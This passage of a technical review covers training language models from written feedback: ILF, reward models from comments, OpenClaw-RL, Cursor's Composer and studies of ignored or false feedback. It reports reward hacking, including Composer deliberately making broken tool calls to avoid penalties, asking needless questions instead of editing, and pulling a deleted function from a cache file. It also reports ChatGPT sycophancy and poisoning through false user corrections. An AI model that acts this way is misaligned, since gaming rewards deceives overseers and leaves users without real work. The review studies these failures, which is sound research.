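However, in ILF only the model that writes the revision receives the comment. The model being trained gets the task and the revised answer, and must infer from many such pairs what the commenters wanted. This loses some of the comment's precision, especially when the revision misses the comment's main point.

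The researchers acknowledge that comparisons are much easier to collect than good comments, and that a reward model preserves people's judgements for later use, while each new round of ILF needs new comments. They also say that their papers do not demonstrate higher sample efficiency. Some evidence for that came later from a different method, ALT. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) found that ALT matched PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on summarisation with 20% of the samples.

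### From comments to labels

A reward model built from comments can be reused, but first a program has to convert each comment into numbers. Sumers and colleagues did this in their shape-collecting game by combining a sentiment score $\zeta$ with a list $f$ of the features the comment referred to. The program then looked for values $w$ of the features that made

$$\zeta\approx f\cdot w$$

For example, "I think Yellow is bad" had a sentiment score of −16 and referred to yellow, so it lowered the estimated value of yellow objects. With live human teachers, the best version earned 42.8% of the maximum score, close to human learners' 44.3%. But it relied on hand-written lists of words, such as synonyms for pink. A single sentiment score also can't represent a remark that praises the start of an attempt and criticises the end.

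*From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) instead uses the language model GPT-4o for this conversion. In its gridworld, an agent crosses a floor plan in ten steps, moving up or right. Only the person giving feedback can see the correct path. After each attempt, GPT-4o receives the person's comment, the agent's path and the positions of furniture. It returns a list of squares, each labelled 1 if the comment implies it is on the correct path and 0 if not. For example, if the comment is "Go above the clock", GPT-4o labels the square above the clock 1.

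If a square has received $a$ ones and $b$ zeros, the estimated probability that it belongs to the path is

$$\frac{0.5+a}{1+a+b}$$

A square nobody has mentioned therefore starts at 0.5, and one favourable comment raises it to 0.75. The agent then takes the path with the highest total. Unlike a reward, a comment can steer the agent towards a square it has never visited.

The 26 participants, mostly university students, gave four rounds of feedback per task. The first comment reduced the number of wrong steps by 42%, more than revealing the true reward for every square the agent had visited did. After four rounds, the agent followed the path perfectly in 25.5% of runs with comments and 25.0% with true rewards for each square. It never followed the path perfectly when people chose the better of two paths, when they only rated the attempt in words such as "amazing", or when it received one true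 score per attempt.

These results depended on telling people how to write their comments. Without guidance, some participants told the agent to follow the grey path to the star, although it could see neither. Others referred to earlier attempts that GPT-4o had no record of. Such comments produced no perfect paths and worked no better than choosing between two paths. The guidance was to mention step numbers or furniture and to avoid directions such as "turn right later". Comments stayed at about 17 words, but GPT-4o could use much more of what people wrote. Even then, only 70.6% of its labels were correct, compared with 63.7% of the labels derived from people's choices between paths.

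The study counted rounds of feedback rather than time, and typing 17 words takes longer than choosing between two pictures. In the robot study by Yang and colleagues, however, comments did save time, and most users preferred them.

### Robot arms and Rubik's cubes

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated two-jointed arm that had to reach a target. The evaluator watched a video with frame numbers and coloured circles for reference, and could write "go to the left of the blue circle" without knowing anything about joint angles. GPT-4o labelled arm positions as good or bad, and a small neural network learned to predict these labels. Ten comments raised the reward by 40%, much more than ten comparisons did, but training on the true reward still worked best.

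In a Rubik's cube task, the agent had to make an orange X on the front face. Ten comments were enough to teach it this, while ten comparisons produced no meaningful improvement. An agent trained with a reward for each correct square got stuck with three of the five orange squares in place.

One of the researchers wrote the comments for the arm and the orange X, so these tests show little about ordinary users. All ten comments on the cube also stated that the goal was an orange X. A comparison cannot convey this, so the experiment mainly shows the advantage of naming the goal. In another test, five comments about making an Italian flag led to nearly twice the reward that comparisons did. The agent did not reach the maximum reward, perhaps because the flag already looked good enough to the evaluator.

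### Teaching a reward model to give reasons

Some reward models write a critique before they judge an answer. If training checks only whether the verdict matches a person's choice, the model can earn credit for a correct verdict with a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) therefore trains the model to write critiques that resemble human ones. The automatic similarity measure is 85.71% accurate, and its mistakes weaken the reward model and make training unstable. Good human critiques are also difficult and expensive to collect.

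*EnGRICH* (2026) tries to get more use out of people's written critiques by extracting general criteria from them. An additional model, MetaCritic, applies these criteria to larger datasets that contain people's choices but no critiques. The resulting reward model does better on seven benchmarks and doesn't need MetaCritic after training.

### When the reward model stops working

Any reward model is a proxy for what people want. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, its score is at best correlated with how well the trained model performs, and optimising it too strongly makes that model less useful. During this over-optimisation, the score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls.

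*Lecture 9*, from the textbook's website, describes how ChatGPT became sycophantic, or too eager to please, in 2025. This happened because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the main rewards in training. The new version did well on standard tests, and users in trials preferred it. Expert testers noticed that something felt off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release.

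Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried to prevent over-optimisation by collecting new expert comments during training. A stronger language model stood in for the human expert.

| | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a 1,000-word story on a given topic | Plan the first experiment for an AI alignment proposal |
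| Model in training | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Gain from training directly on the expert's scores | 39 points out of 100 | 18 points out of 100 |

The proxy was a copy of the model in training, used as a grader. In one version of the method, its weights stay fixed and only its instructions change:

1. The expert comments on and scores fresh outputs.
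2. A strong language model turns ten of these assessments into a grading guide, or rubric. It does this repeatedly, and the software keeps the three rubrics that agree best with the expert on other outputs.
3. The model trains for 50 steps on the proxy's scores.
4. The expert scores about 100 new outputs. If the average has not clearly fallen, training continues from step 3. If it has, training stops and the process returns to step 1.

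The other version fine-tunes the proxy to reproduce the expert's full written assessments. It starts with several thousand assessments and adds half as many at fixed intervals. These proxies resisted over-optimisation better, so Ye and Benton did not wait for the expert's scores to fall before updating them.

The table shows how much of the gain from direct training each version recovered.

| Task | How the proxy learned from the expert | Expert samples, compared with direct training | Gain recovered |
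|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Not at all | Only for checking progress | 8% |
| Stories | Rubrics | 1/50 | Up to 35% |
| Stories | Fine-tuning on fewer samples | As few as 1/20 | About 80% |
| Stories | Fine-tuning on more samples | 1/3 | 100% |
| Plans | Not at all | Only for checking progress | 39% |
| Plans | Rubrics | 1/30 | About 35% |
| Plans | Fine-tuning | 1/10 | 100% |

For stories, the rubric version used about 3,000 expert samples. The ratios in the table imply roughly 7,500 for the smaller fine-tuning run and 50,000 for the larger one. Rubrics didn't help with research plans, and for stories nearly all of their benefit came from the first update. The rubric version used most of its expert samples to choose rubrics and check for over-optimisation.

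### Predicting when a proxy will fail

Ye and Benton also looked for a way to judge a proxy before training on it. For a small training step, the change in the expert's average score is approximately

$$\Delta J_{\text{exp}}\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{exp}}\,A_{\text{pr}}\right]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $R_{\text{exp}}$ is the expert's score for an output, and $A_{\text{pr}}$ is the output's advantage according to the proxy. The expert's average should therefore rise if the expert tends to prefer the outputs that the proxy favours. Proxies that agreed more closely with the expert at the start did usually work better. But the formula was too optimistic, and a related estimate often predicted progress while the expert's scores were falling. One possible reason is that outputs can suddenly become incoherent or far too long, which lowers quality faster than ordinary progress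 raises it.

Agreement also declined during training, as the model began to write things the proxy had not been trained to judge. Training the proxy on comments about the model's newer outputs helped. When Ye and Benton restarted Qwen3-8B from its original weights, proxies from the second and third rounds of fine-tuning recovered the full gain, while a proxy trained only on comments about the original model's stories did not.

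Claude, the expert model, also scored the final results, so recovering 100% of the gain means it scored them as highly as the results of direct training. Human readers might have judged the stories differently. The study covered two tasks, with only one or two runs per method.

### What a number loses and what it keeps

Ye and Benton tested a proxy that learned from scores without comments. With as much data as the larger fine-tuning run, it led to over-optimisation within 200 steps of every update. In another test, proxies that learned from comments alone did as well as proxies that had both, recovering about 80% of the gain, so the comments already contained what the proxy needed to learn. However, the score-only proxy produced its score directly, while the others wrote an assessment first, so some of their advantage may come from reasoning before grading.

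In all of these reward-model methods, the model in training still receives only numbers. It doesn't receive the expert's reasons for disliking a story, or any remark that the conversion leaves out, such as a gridworld participant's advice to "go up more on the right". But it gets far more feedback, because a reward model can apply what it learned from a comment on one summary to every later output, whereas ILF gets only a single example to imitate from that comment.

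Another advantage of ILF is stability. The model learns to imitate a fixed set of examples, so it does not keep searching for outputs that exploit a faulty score. But Scheurer and colleagues found that ILF moved the model further from its starting point than training on human-written summaries did. In reinforcement learning, larger shifts tend to accompany more undesirable behaviour, though it is unclear whether this is true of ILF.

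### The people who write the comments

Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on collecting their data and paying human judges. This is about $8 for each of the 5,000 training posts, and for each post an annotator wrote a comment, chose between two summaries and wrote an ideal one. Comments on code cost more. Chen and colleagues paid annotators an average of $23 per program for 27 minutes of work, which included correcting the program. Of the 128 comments intended for the final model, 50 were not useful for training because they never led to a revision that passed the tests.

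Ye and Benton's smaller fine-tuning run for stories used 7,500 assessments. At 27 minutes each, these would take one person about 3,400 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. Judging research plans would also require specialists, who would have to be available whenever the proxy needed an update.

Relying on fewer people is also risky, because each person's tastes and habits count for more. In the gridworld study, two participants commenting on the same rooms produced labels that overlapped by only 10% on average, or 22% when given instructions. Corrections that users make during ordinary work would be easier to collect, but they will rarely have read instructions on how to phrase them.

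## Corrections gathered from tools and users: Composer 2.5 and OpenClaw-RL

A coding assistant receives corrections in ordinary use, when tools return errors and users complain, rephrase a request or ask for a change. Two systems from 2026 turn the assistant's mistakes and users' replies into written hints and train on them with self-distillation. Composer 2.5 is a commercial coding model that Cursor released in May. OpenClaw-RL, a research system from March, trains a personal assistant on its users' replies while they use it.

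### A hint at the point of the mistake

Composer works inside Cursor's code editor, which was renamed Grok Build at the end of November 2026 (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). The model reads and edits files, runs commands and searches a codebase, so one rollout can contain hundreds of tool calls and hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a model that tries to call a tool it doesn't have, receives the error "Tool not found", and continues with hundreds of valid calls. The bad call has almost no effect on the final reward. If the task succeeds, GRPO would even make the bad call slightly more likely.

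Cursor's "targeted textual feedback" deals with the bad call separately:

1. The training code inserts a hint at the turn with the mistake, such as "Reminder: Available tools…" followed by a list of tools.
2. The model computes its token probabilities with the hint in view. The missing tool becomes less likely and a valid replacement more likely.
3. The training code moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards these new ones, for that turn only.

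The ordinary reward still trains the model on the whole rollout. SDPO instead gives the self-teacher feedback on an entire answer and uses the result in place of GRPO's advantage. A hint that lists tools also doesn't show how to solve the user's task, so it seems less likely to cause the overconfidence that worked solutions caused in mathematics.

Two months earlier, Cursor had handled such habits with numerical rewards. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes extra rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool use, such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. When a new bad habit appeared, such as long reasoning inside code comments, the researchers sometimes added another reward.

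The announcement doesn't report the hints' effect separately. Composer 2.5 also trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, so its overall improvement can't be credited to text feedback. The headline of TechTalks' *How Cursor's Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) therefore claims more than the published evidence supports. In AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), a write-up of a conference talk, Cursor's Lee Robinson called the technique "very valuable" but gave no figures.

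Cursor also hasn't explained how it chooses the turns or writes the hints. A program could do both when the model calls a missing tool. The announcement lists confusing explanations as another target, and for those a person or another model has to decide what was confusing.

### A judge for the user's next message

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the model behind it on whatever follows each of the model's actions, such as a user's reply, a tool's output or a test result.

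A judge model receives the assistant's action and what came next. It first votes +1 if the action worked, −1 if it failed, or 0 if the evidence is unclear. If there are several votes, the majority decides. The judge is instructed to vote −1 when the user asks the assistant to redo, rephrase or change something, and +1 when the user says thanks or moves on, or when a tool returns a successful result.

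If the judge then finds a useful correction in the reply, it turns the correction into a hint of one to three sentences. Both "Thanks, looks good" and "you should have checked the file first" produce a vote, but only the second produces a hint. Wang and colleagues don't require a hint for every reply because forced hints tend to be poor and make training unstable.

At each token $i$ of the answer, the training code minimises a weighted sum:

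$$w_{\text{vote}}\,V_i+w_{\text{hint}}\,H_i$$

Here $V_i$ is GRPO's loss, which uses the vote, and $H_i$ is a self-distillation loss, which uses the hint. Both weights are 1 in the experiments. A real user's request gets only one answer, so GRPO has no group to average over and uses the vote itself as the advantage of every token in the answer. If there is no hint, the second term is zero.

Judging and training run in the background, so users don't have to wait for them. In the personal-assistant experiments, the system updated the model after every 16 samples.

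### Choosing a hint and limiting its effect

The judge writes three versions of each hint. To choose between them, the training code compares the model's $k$ most likely tokens at position $i$ without the hint, $S_i^q$, with its $k$ most likely tokens given hint $h$, $S_{i,h}^p$. It counts the tokens that appear in both sets:

$$O[h,i]=\left|S_i^q\cap S_{i,h}^p\right|$$

With $k=4$, the count at each position runs from 0 to 4. The code adds up the counts over the answer and keeps the hint with the highest total. This rule avoids hints that cause large, erratic updates by making the model favour words it would otherwise almost never write. But a hint that changed nothing would get a perfect score, so the rule works only if the judge has already removed empty hints.

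The code then gives each of the model's four likeliest tokens $v$ an advantage:

$$A_v=w_v\;\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\ln\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(v)},\,-C,\,C\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model without the hint, $\pi_T$ is the model with it, and $w_v$ is the token's share of the four tokens' total probability. The clip keeps the logarithm between $-C$ and $C$, with $C=1$ for personal assistants.

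Suppose a user dislikes bold type and the assistant is about to begin an answer. The probabilities below are invented and sum to 1 across the four tokens.

| Next token | Without hint | With hint | Log ratio | After the limit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `**` (starts bold type) | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 | −1.00 | −0.60 |
| `Sara` | 0.20 | 0.45 | +0.81 | +0.81 | +0.16 |
| `The` | 0.12 | 0.35 | +1.07 | +1.00 | +0.12 |
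| `To` | 0.08 | 0.17 | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.06 |

Without the limit, the bold marker's advantage would be −1.80, three times as strong. The limit makes a token that becomes 20 times less likely count the same as one that becomes 2.7 times less likely. A second limit, borrowed from PPO, removes the incentive to push a token's probability more than 20% below or 28% above its value before the update. These limits apply to one update at a time, so repeated corrections can still add up to a large change.

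### Preferences learned in about ten sessions

Wang and colleagues tested the system with three users, all played by a language model, who worked with the assistant on school mathematics problems. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!" Each session opened with a fixed message that did not mention the user's preference. The researchers counted the sessions needed before the assistant's first response satisfied the user three times in a row.

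| Method | Three users sharing one model | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Written memory (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Written memory (Cognee) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The figure of 10.3 sessions is an average over three users who shared a model, so each also benefited from the other two's conversations. With separate models, training was no faster than saving notes about the user and adding them to the prompt. Sharing did more than pool the data, since the three users' sessions totaled about 31 with the shared model and 45 with separate ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the three users' preferences were related.

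Hints helped when the system chose them with the overlap rule, but not when it picked them at random. With a larger assistant of 32 billion parameters, the average was 12.5 sessions with the overlap rule, 15.8 with votes alone and 16.1 with votes and random hints.

The number of tokens that each hint could affect mattered even more. It took an average of 20.2 sessions when hints affected the two most likely tokens, 10.3 with the top four, and 9.8 with the top 20. When hints affected only the token the model had written, the average rose to 31.0, more than twice as long as with no hints. In a separate test on mathematics with a code tool, removing the limit on the log ratio made answers grow until half of them hit the maximum length, compared with a fifth with the limit in place.

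These figures are averages of five runs, and the criteria cover only style. One comment for the teacher went from "Correct answer: 189 hours" to several paragraphs of praise, including "Brilliant work!" This meets the simulated teacher's criteria, but a real teacher might find it excessive.

### Using the reply without a judge

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, apply SDPO directly to conversations without the judge or the hint, putting the user's next message in the self-teacher's input. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model adds "water is wet" after its "YES", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." With the complaint in its input, the self-teacher gives the extra words a lower probability, so training discourages them.

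Unlike Wang and colleagues, they trained on messages from real people. Their data was about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a collection of chats selected for signs of feedback such as complaints and requests for revision. Qwen3-8B improved by 0.8 to 2.6 points on all five tests, which covered general requests, instruction following, hard problems, creative writing and knowledge. With 14,000 conversations chosen at random, the gains were smaller, and the score on hard mathematics and coding problems fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

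SDPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on general requests from 37.9 to 46.1. When Kleine Buening and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate the answers in the same conversations, which older OpenAI models had written, its score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so SDPO's gains did not come from copying those answers.

Replies unrelated to the answer produced little training signal. After the model drafted an email, a user's next message, "What is 27\*4?", barely changed the probabilities the model assigned to the email's tokens. This supports the view that SDPO responds to the content of feedback, but the evidence comes from selected examples, and the researchers did not train a model on mismatched replies.

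OpenClaw-RL also used simulated users to test how quickly the method learns one person's preferences. For a user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions. When another simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted.

### Polite users and hidden failures

Users don't always complain when an assistant fails. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied how this affects a small model (0.6 billion parameters) that shops in a simulated online store by day and trains each night on its apparent successes. A separate model judged which attempts had succeeded, using only the request and the user's reaction. The shopping model initially scored 13 out of 100, and training on the true outcomes raised its score to about 62.

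With simulated users who were often polite, three of five runs fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night. In one case, a user wanted loafers, the model bought nothing, and the user warmly thanked it for trying before leaving. The judge gave this reaction the highest possible score. One to three such lessons were enough to ruin a run, because the model learned to stop buying anything.

Kongsilp then built a judge that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. After two weeks, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60, while the fifth had collapsed after the judge misread a single farewell. The stricter judge accepted few lessons, and the model's skill faded in the other four runs too. By day 60 they scored between 9 and 22, even though almost all their lessons were correct.

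Judging user reactions more accurately can't help when the user doesn't know what happened. In a customer-service simulation, customers could not see whether the assistant had changed their booking or order. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures that customers had thanked the assistant for.

OpenClaw-RL also instructs its judge to treat thanks and moving on as signs of success. It may be less fragile than Kongsilp's tiny model, because its judge sees the assistant's response as well as the user's reaction and because it trains on negative votes too. Wang and colleagues' experiment did not test whether it is less fragile, since their simulated users asked for revisions whenever they were dissatisfied.

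### User behaviour as a reward

Cursor has also trained Composer on its users' behaviour, but without using their words as hints. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, and updates the model. Cursor can release a new version to users about every five hours.

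In live comparisons with Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But the model also found two ways to avoid a bad reward:

- **Broken tool calls.** The system originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. On tasks it was likely to fail, the model learned to make a broken call deliberately, so the failure never counted against it. Cursor began to include these calls as negative examples.
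- **Unnecessary questions.** Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the rate of editing fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

A user who complained, "Stop asking and fix the bug," would have identified the second problem directly. With only rewards, engineers have to infer it from changes in the model's behaviour. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users at least make cheating easier to notice than a simulated test does, because people trying to get work done object when the model fails them.

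### Reading a correction and predicting its effect

A written correction has a clear advantage over a reward for people overseeing a model, because they can read it. They can check the list of tools in a Composer hint and delete it before training if it is inaccurate. With OpenClaw-RL, they can also compare the judge's hint with the user's message to check for distortion. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method avoids this distortion by using the message itself, but it doesn't produce a plain statement of what the model should learn.

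Their method does allow a more detailed check, because an auditor can see before an update whether training will encourage or discourage each word in the old answer. When a user asked for a more formal email, the tokens with strongly negative advantages included "Hey", "Quick" and "Just".

Reading the users' messages doesn't show how an update will change the model's other answers. The same weights produce emails, messages to friends and computer programs, so training on the request for formality could affect all of them. The 4-billion-parameter model that improved on general requests also got worse at hard mathematics and coding problems, where its score fell from 9.0 to 7.8. An audit of the text therefore has to include tests of the trained model.

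Written hints also address only the faults that someone has noticed. During training, Composer 2.5 recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file instead of working out the solution. Nobody could have written a hint against this until Cursor discovered it with monitoring tools.

### Whose corrections count

The two systems give users very different amounts of influence. In Robinson's account of Composer's training, users rate responses and leave comments, and Cursor classifies the weaknesses these reveal and decides what to improve. In OpenClaw-RL, a user's reply passes only through the judge before it can change the model's weights.

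Neither approach collects feedback from every user. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train on the prompts, code and editor actions of users who turn off its Privacy Mode. Their work may differ from that of users who keep it on, such as companies with confidential code. Any method that needs a next message also misses people who give up without replying. Of the roughly 20,000 conversations in WildFeedback, about 6,000 contained no reply to train on.

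When people share a model, their wishes can conflict. The simulated student wanted work that didn't look AI-written, and a real teacher using the same assistant might want it to refuse that request. This caused no difficulty in the experiment because each user wanted a different style for a different job. Nobody tested two users who wanted opposite things from the same request. OpenClaw-RL has no rule for settling such conflicts, so the outcome would probably depend on who corrected the model more often or more recently. Kleine Buening and colleagues' test with a reversed preference suggests that recent corrections can quickly override earlier ones.

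Some users may also give false corrections on purpose. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single ordinary user's feedback can change a model's behaviour for everyone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that misleading corrections could poison their model and call for stronger filtering of the training data. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method cannot distinguish honest feedback from manipulation. They suggest adding principles to the self-teacher's prompt to guide how it interprets a user's message, but have not tested this.

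Giving each user a separate model would contain both problems, since a bad correction would affect only the person who made it. But that model may also store private information from the user's conversations, and Wang and colleagues point out that this makes it an attractive target for attackers.

### Testing and undoing an update

Cursor tests each new version from its real-time training before release and holds back any version that does significantly worse. The tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor engineers' own coding sessions. Such tests can catch a loss of coding ability but miss a change that nobody thought to measure. Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring, not these tests, with revealing the drop in editing.

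OpenClaw-RL's published procedure has no equivalent step. After each update, the system sends the new weights straight to the model that is answering users.

Undoing a correction is harder than undoing a line of code. Restoring an earlier copy of the model also removes every useful correction made since. Kongsilp's design puts everything the model learns into a small add-on to its frozen weights, which makes a complete reset easy, but removing the add-on erases the good lessons along with the bad. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that training on the opposite correction can reverse a preference, but the new training may have its own side effects.

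Written memory doesn't have this problem, because a user can find the wrong note and delete it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the two memory systems learned individual users' preferences about as quickly as training did, but they made the prompt longer each time the assistant answered.

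## When feedback is ignored, misread or wrong

A user can delete a bad note from an assistant's memory only after noticing that something went wrong. The table shows five ways feedback can go wrong, using an invented example of a program that averages customer ratings and crashes when the list is empty.

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The model ignores correct feedback | The error report identifies the empty list, but the revised program still crashes on it |
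| The model blames the wrong cause | The list is empty because the program failed to load a file, but the model just sets the average of an empty list to 0 |
| The model misreads an ambiguous phrase | The user says "leave out the bad ratings", meaning damaged entries, and the model removes the one-star ratings |
| The feedback is false | A reviewer wrongly insists that ratings run from 1 to 10, and the model rescales them |
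| The feedback gives away the answer | The message reveals that the test expects 4.2, and the model writes a program that always prints 4.2 |

When feedback is ignored, misread or wrong, it spoils one answer within a conversation, but it can affect every later answer if a developer trains the model on the exchange. Researchers have measured the damage within conversations much more often than the damage from training.

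### Correct feedback that doesn't help

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2025) tested how well models use feedback under almost ideal conditions. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and the nine tasks included competition mathematics, factual questions, exam questions and five-digit multiplication. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake. It had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution, but software masked the final answer if the explanation revealed it. The tested model then tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in view.

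Scores rose quickly over the first two to four attempts, then levelled off below the target, the score an ideal model would get by making full use of the feedback. The best models stayed 15–25% below the target on the 2024 AIME, or roughly five to seven problems, and 3–8% below it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Both Claude versions became nearly perfect at ordinary multiplication. No model got more than 20% right when multiplying the same digits in base 16, although the feedback was also less reliable on this task.

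Better explanations did help. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the AIME with GPT-4.1 mini's feedback, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But models often failed to rule out answers they had been told were wrong. On four-option questions, they often kept returning to the same one or two options, even though trying a different option each time would have found the right answer by the fourth try.

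Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the questions that Claude still got wrong after ten tries by cause of error. Depending on the task, it attributed 63–100% of them to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Faulty feedback accounted for 25–31% on two of the four tasks analyzed. Human annotators agreed with o4-mini on 96% of a sample.

The researchers looked for a cause. They tested three factors, and none predicted whether a model would accept a correction: its confidence in its first answer, the familiarity of the topic (estimated from Wikipedia page views), and the number of reasoning steps a problem required. Different models got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone can't explain the problem. Making the answers more random barely helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding those the model had already tried helped more, but scores still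 fell short of the target.

These tests don't rule out that the wrong attempts in the prompt mislead the model. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model continue a smaller model's faulty solutions. The larger model was right 82% of the time when it started these problems from scratch. When it continued from near the end of the faulty solution, it was right 29% of the time and gave the smaller model's wrong answer 35% of the time. Yet when the researchers asked it to list the mistakes in such solutions, 73–81% of the mistakes it listed were real, even where it could rarely continue correctly. A model can apparently recognise an error and still build on it. Similarly, when Hübotter and colleagues put the failed attempt in SDPO's self-teacher prompt, the new answers stayed closer to that attempt.

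Some models almost never read the feedback. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that turns past feedback into written instructions, which an agent can open when it needs them. Qwen3.5-9B opened them less than 1% of the time, and its score barely changed. GLM-5.2, a stronger model, opened them 80% of the time when it had written them itself, and its score rose from 81.1 to 87.5.

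### Why user feedback can still help a lot

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, report much more encouraging results. They took 1,000 examples from real conversations in which a user corrected or questioned an answer, then had models revise the answer with and without that feedback. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the user's issue 70% of the time without the feedback and 89% with it. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 26% to 53%.

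Both results can be true because the studies use different reference points. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much feedback improves a model, while Jiang and colleagues measured how far a model with feedback still falls short of the best possible score. Even with the user's comment, Gemini left 11% of the issues unresolved and Qwen left 47%.

The tasks also differed. A user who writes that a recipe should be vegan has already stated the fix, while Jiang and colleagues masked the answer, so the model had to work it out. To test how much stating the fix helps, Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers to programming, mathematics and logic questions. Qwen3-8B fixed 49.2% of these errors without feedback, 59.5% when told that something was wrong, 65.9% when told what was wrong, and 80.8% when told how to fix it.

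The figures for real conversations are less certain than those for planted errors. A judge model decided whether each revision had resolved the issue. Its agreement with human annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real conversations.

### Judges that miss the correction

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare pairs of revisions, one written with feedback and one without. They looked at cases where only the revision written with feedback had fixed the problem, so the judge should always have chosen it. The judge did so in 54.6% of cases with planted errors and revisions by Gemini 3 Flash, and in 34% of cases from real conversations, though the low agreement with annotators makes the second figure less reliable.

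A model seems to have most trouble judging errors that it can't fix by itself. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose correctly 87.7% of the time on questions where it could fix the error unaided, and 72.2% of the time where it had needed feedback. The judge also seemed to favour changes in style, which were more common in revisions written without feedback.

A developer who used such a judge to supply rewards might therefore train a model to produce polished answers that still contain the error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to apply to training, but did not train any models.

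Training can waste good feedback in another way. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (Moeini, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that distillation from a teacher model that has been given the feedback can pass on the teacher's unrelated preferences, while much of the feedback's advice goes unused. For example, a student model trained with feedback about a wrong date might also pick up phrases the teacher often uses. The paper's method compares the teacher's predictions with and without the feedback, which helps to isolate what the feedback changed. It did better than ordinary distillation on tests of knowledge and agent performance.

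### Blaming the wrong cause

An accurate error message can still lead to a bad repair. Tayal and colleagues point out that a model may receive correct output from a tool and still misidentify the root cause. In the ratings example, the crash report is accurate, but returning 0 hides the fact that the file is missing.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MulFeRL*, measured the effect of explanations that contain a wrong diagnosis. They trained two models with accurate feedback, then at test time gave each one different kinds of feedback before a second attempt. The table shows average accuracy across eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning.

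| Feedback before the answer | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None, first attempt | 46.3% | 68.4% |
| Only whether the first attempt was right | 47.3% | 69.1% |
| An accurate explanation | 51.7% | 72.1% |
| An explanation with a corrupted diagnosis | 44.8% | 67.0% |
| An explanation based on the opposite verdict | 43.8% | 66.2% |

The models did worse after a wrong explanation than after a verdict alone, and worse than if they had made no second attempt. They had learned to rely on explanations, which makes accurate ones more useful and may make false ones more harmful. But a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, without any explanations, also fell from 61.2% to 58.7% accuracy when its feedback came from the opposite verdict.

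All of these errors stayed within one exchange. Li and colleagues did not train models on corrupted diagnoses, so their results don't show whether such errors would persist in the weights. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests they could, because self-distillation makes the student follow the teacher closely at every token and might reinforce a wrong step. The paper offers this as a possible reason why SDPO collapsed on difficult mathematics, but does not test the explanation by corrupting the feedback.

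Training can also teach a critic to attribute errors to the wrong cause, because critics, like reward models, can receive reward for a correct verdict with a bad reason. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) points out that random guesses are right about half the time, so a good score on verdicts is weak evidence that the critic's explanations are correct.

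### Ambiguous remarks

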